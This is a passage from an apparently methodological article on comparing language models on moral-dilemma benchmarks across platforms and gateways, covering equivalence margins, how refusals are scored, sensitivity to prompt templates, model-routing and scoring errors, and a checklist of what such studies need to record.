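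The margin also has to fit the claim. If each model's score shifts by less than m points between platforms, any two models more than 2m points apart will keep their order. A margin of 10 points therefore guarantees the order only of models more than 20 points apart. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the seven API scores for sycophancy spanned just 19 points, so equivalence within 10 points wouldn't have guaranteed the order of any pair.

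Two models that are equivalent under one protocol may differ under another. GPT-4o and o3 differed by 2 points on the permissibility question, with a 90% interval of roughly −5 to 1, which is within a 10-point equivalence margin, but they differed by 72 points on the original trolley prompt.

### Common gateways and shared software

Many researchers try to avoid differences between platforms by sending all their requests through one service. Singh and colleagues used OpenRouter for all ten models in CORDA to keep the generation settings consistent. A shared gateway lets the tester use one request format for every provider, which makes errors less likely than writing a separate script for each.

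Using OpenRouter standardises only the request. Each provider's hidden processing still applies, and OpenRouter also selects the host and handles unsupported settings in its own way. CORDA's models included the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-OSS 20B, which different hosts can serve, so a score could depend on which host answered.

CORDA also applies one scoring rule to every model. If a model refuses or the software can't read its reply, the benchmark assigns the outcome that would follow from doing nothing. Singh and colleagues reason that inaction has foreseeable consequences and is therefore a moral choice. The rule keeps every dilemma in the score, but it makes refusals look like moral preferences. GPT-OSS 20B refused 19.0% of prompts, while the other nine models each refused fewer than 2.6%. If a model would divert a trolley in 90% of the runs it answers but refuses 19%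 of all runs, the rule lowers its rate to 73%. A filter at one host could lower the rate in the same way, even if the model itself is identical on other hosts.

Shared evaluation software has similar limits. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, tested models from four companies with the same templates and a temperature of 0, and logged the provider, model identifier and endpoint version. They compared 11 ways of prompting. For a task that assigns fault in real-life quarrels, two of them gave these accuracy scores:

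| Prompting method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A role for the model to adopt | 60% | 48% |
| Five solved examples with short reasons | 57% | 60% |

GPT-4.1 leads by 12 points with the first method and trails by 3 with the second. The paper has only 176 test items across its four datasets, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Still, the shared template clearly wasn't neutral, because Gemini depended much more on the examples than GPT-4.1 did. Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but a tester still has to run each model with several templates.

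Using the same code for every model doesn't guarantee that each request reaches the intended model. Gringras used the same code for all six models and sent requests through LiteLLM, a library that gives different providers' APIs a common format, but Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 2,000 of the replies that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro. The stored prompts for another 66 replies, from GPT-5.2, belonged to different questions. GPT-5.2 also didn't accept a temperature setting, so it couldn't run at 0 like the others. Gringras could exclude the wrong replies because the records included the model and prompt behind each one.

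Errors in the scoring code can be just as large. While testing other software, Gringras found that a faulty text-matching rule had created a false gap of 48 points. He found the error by comparing the raw replies with their scores, which would have been impossible if he had kept only the final percentages.

### What a study must record

For other researchers to repeat a comparison, or find out why a repeat gives a different result, the study must record:

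- **Target and access:** whether the claim is about a model or a product, and whether requests went through an app, the provider's own API or a gateway. For an app, this includes the subscription, memory and tools. For a gateway, it includes the host.
- **Model:** the identifier in the request, the identifier in each reply, and the system fingerprint if the API returns one.
- **Time:** the date and time of every request, and the order in which the tester ran the platforms.
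- **Protocol:** the exact text of every prompt, including the system prompt, answer labels, option orders and any follow-up, and whether each dilemma had its own chat.
- **Settings:** temperature, reasoning effort and length limit, including which ones the platform rejected, ignored or left at the default.
- **Replies and scoring:** every raw reply, including refusals and errors, with the scoring code, the version of any judge model and the reason for each exclusion.
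- **Uncertainty:** the numbers of dilemmas, wordings, repeats and days, any equivalence margin and when the tester chose it, and which sources of variation the intervals cover. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, specifies that its intervals cover the choice of its 225 vignettes but not changes in the prompt.
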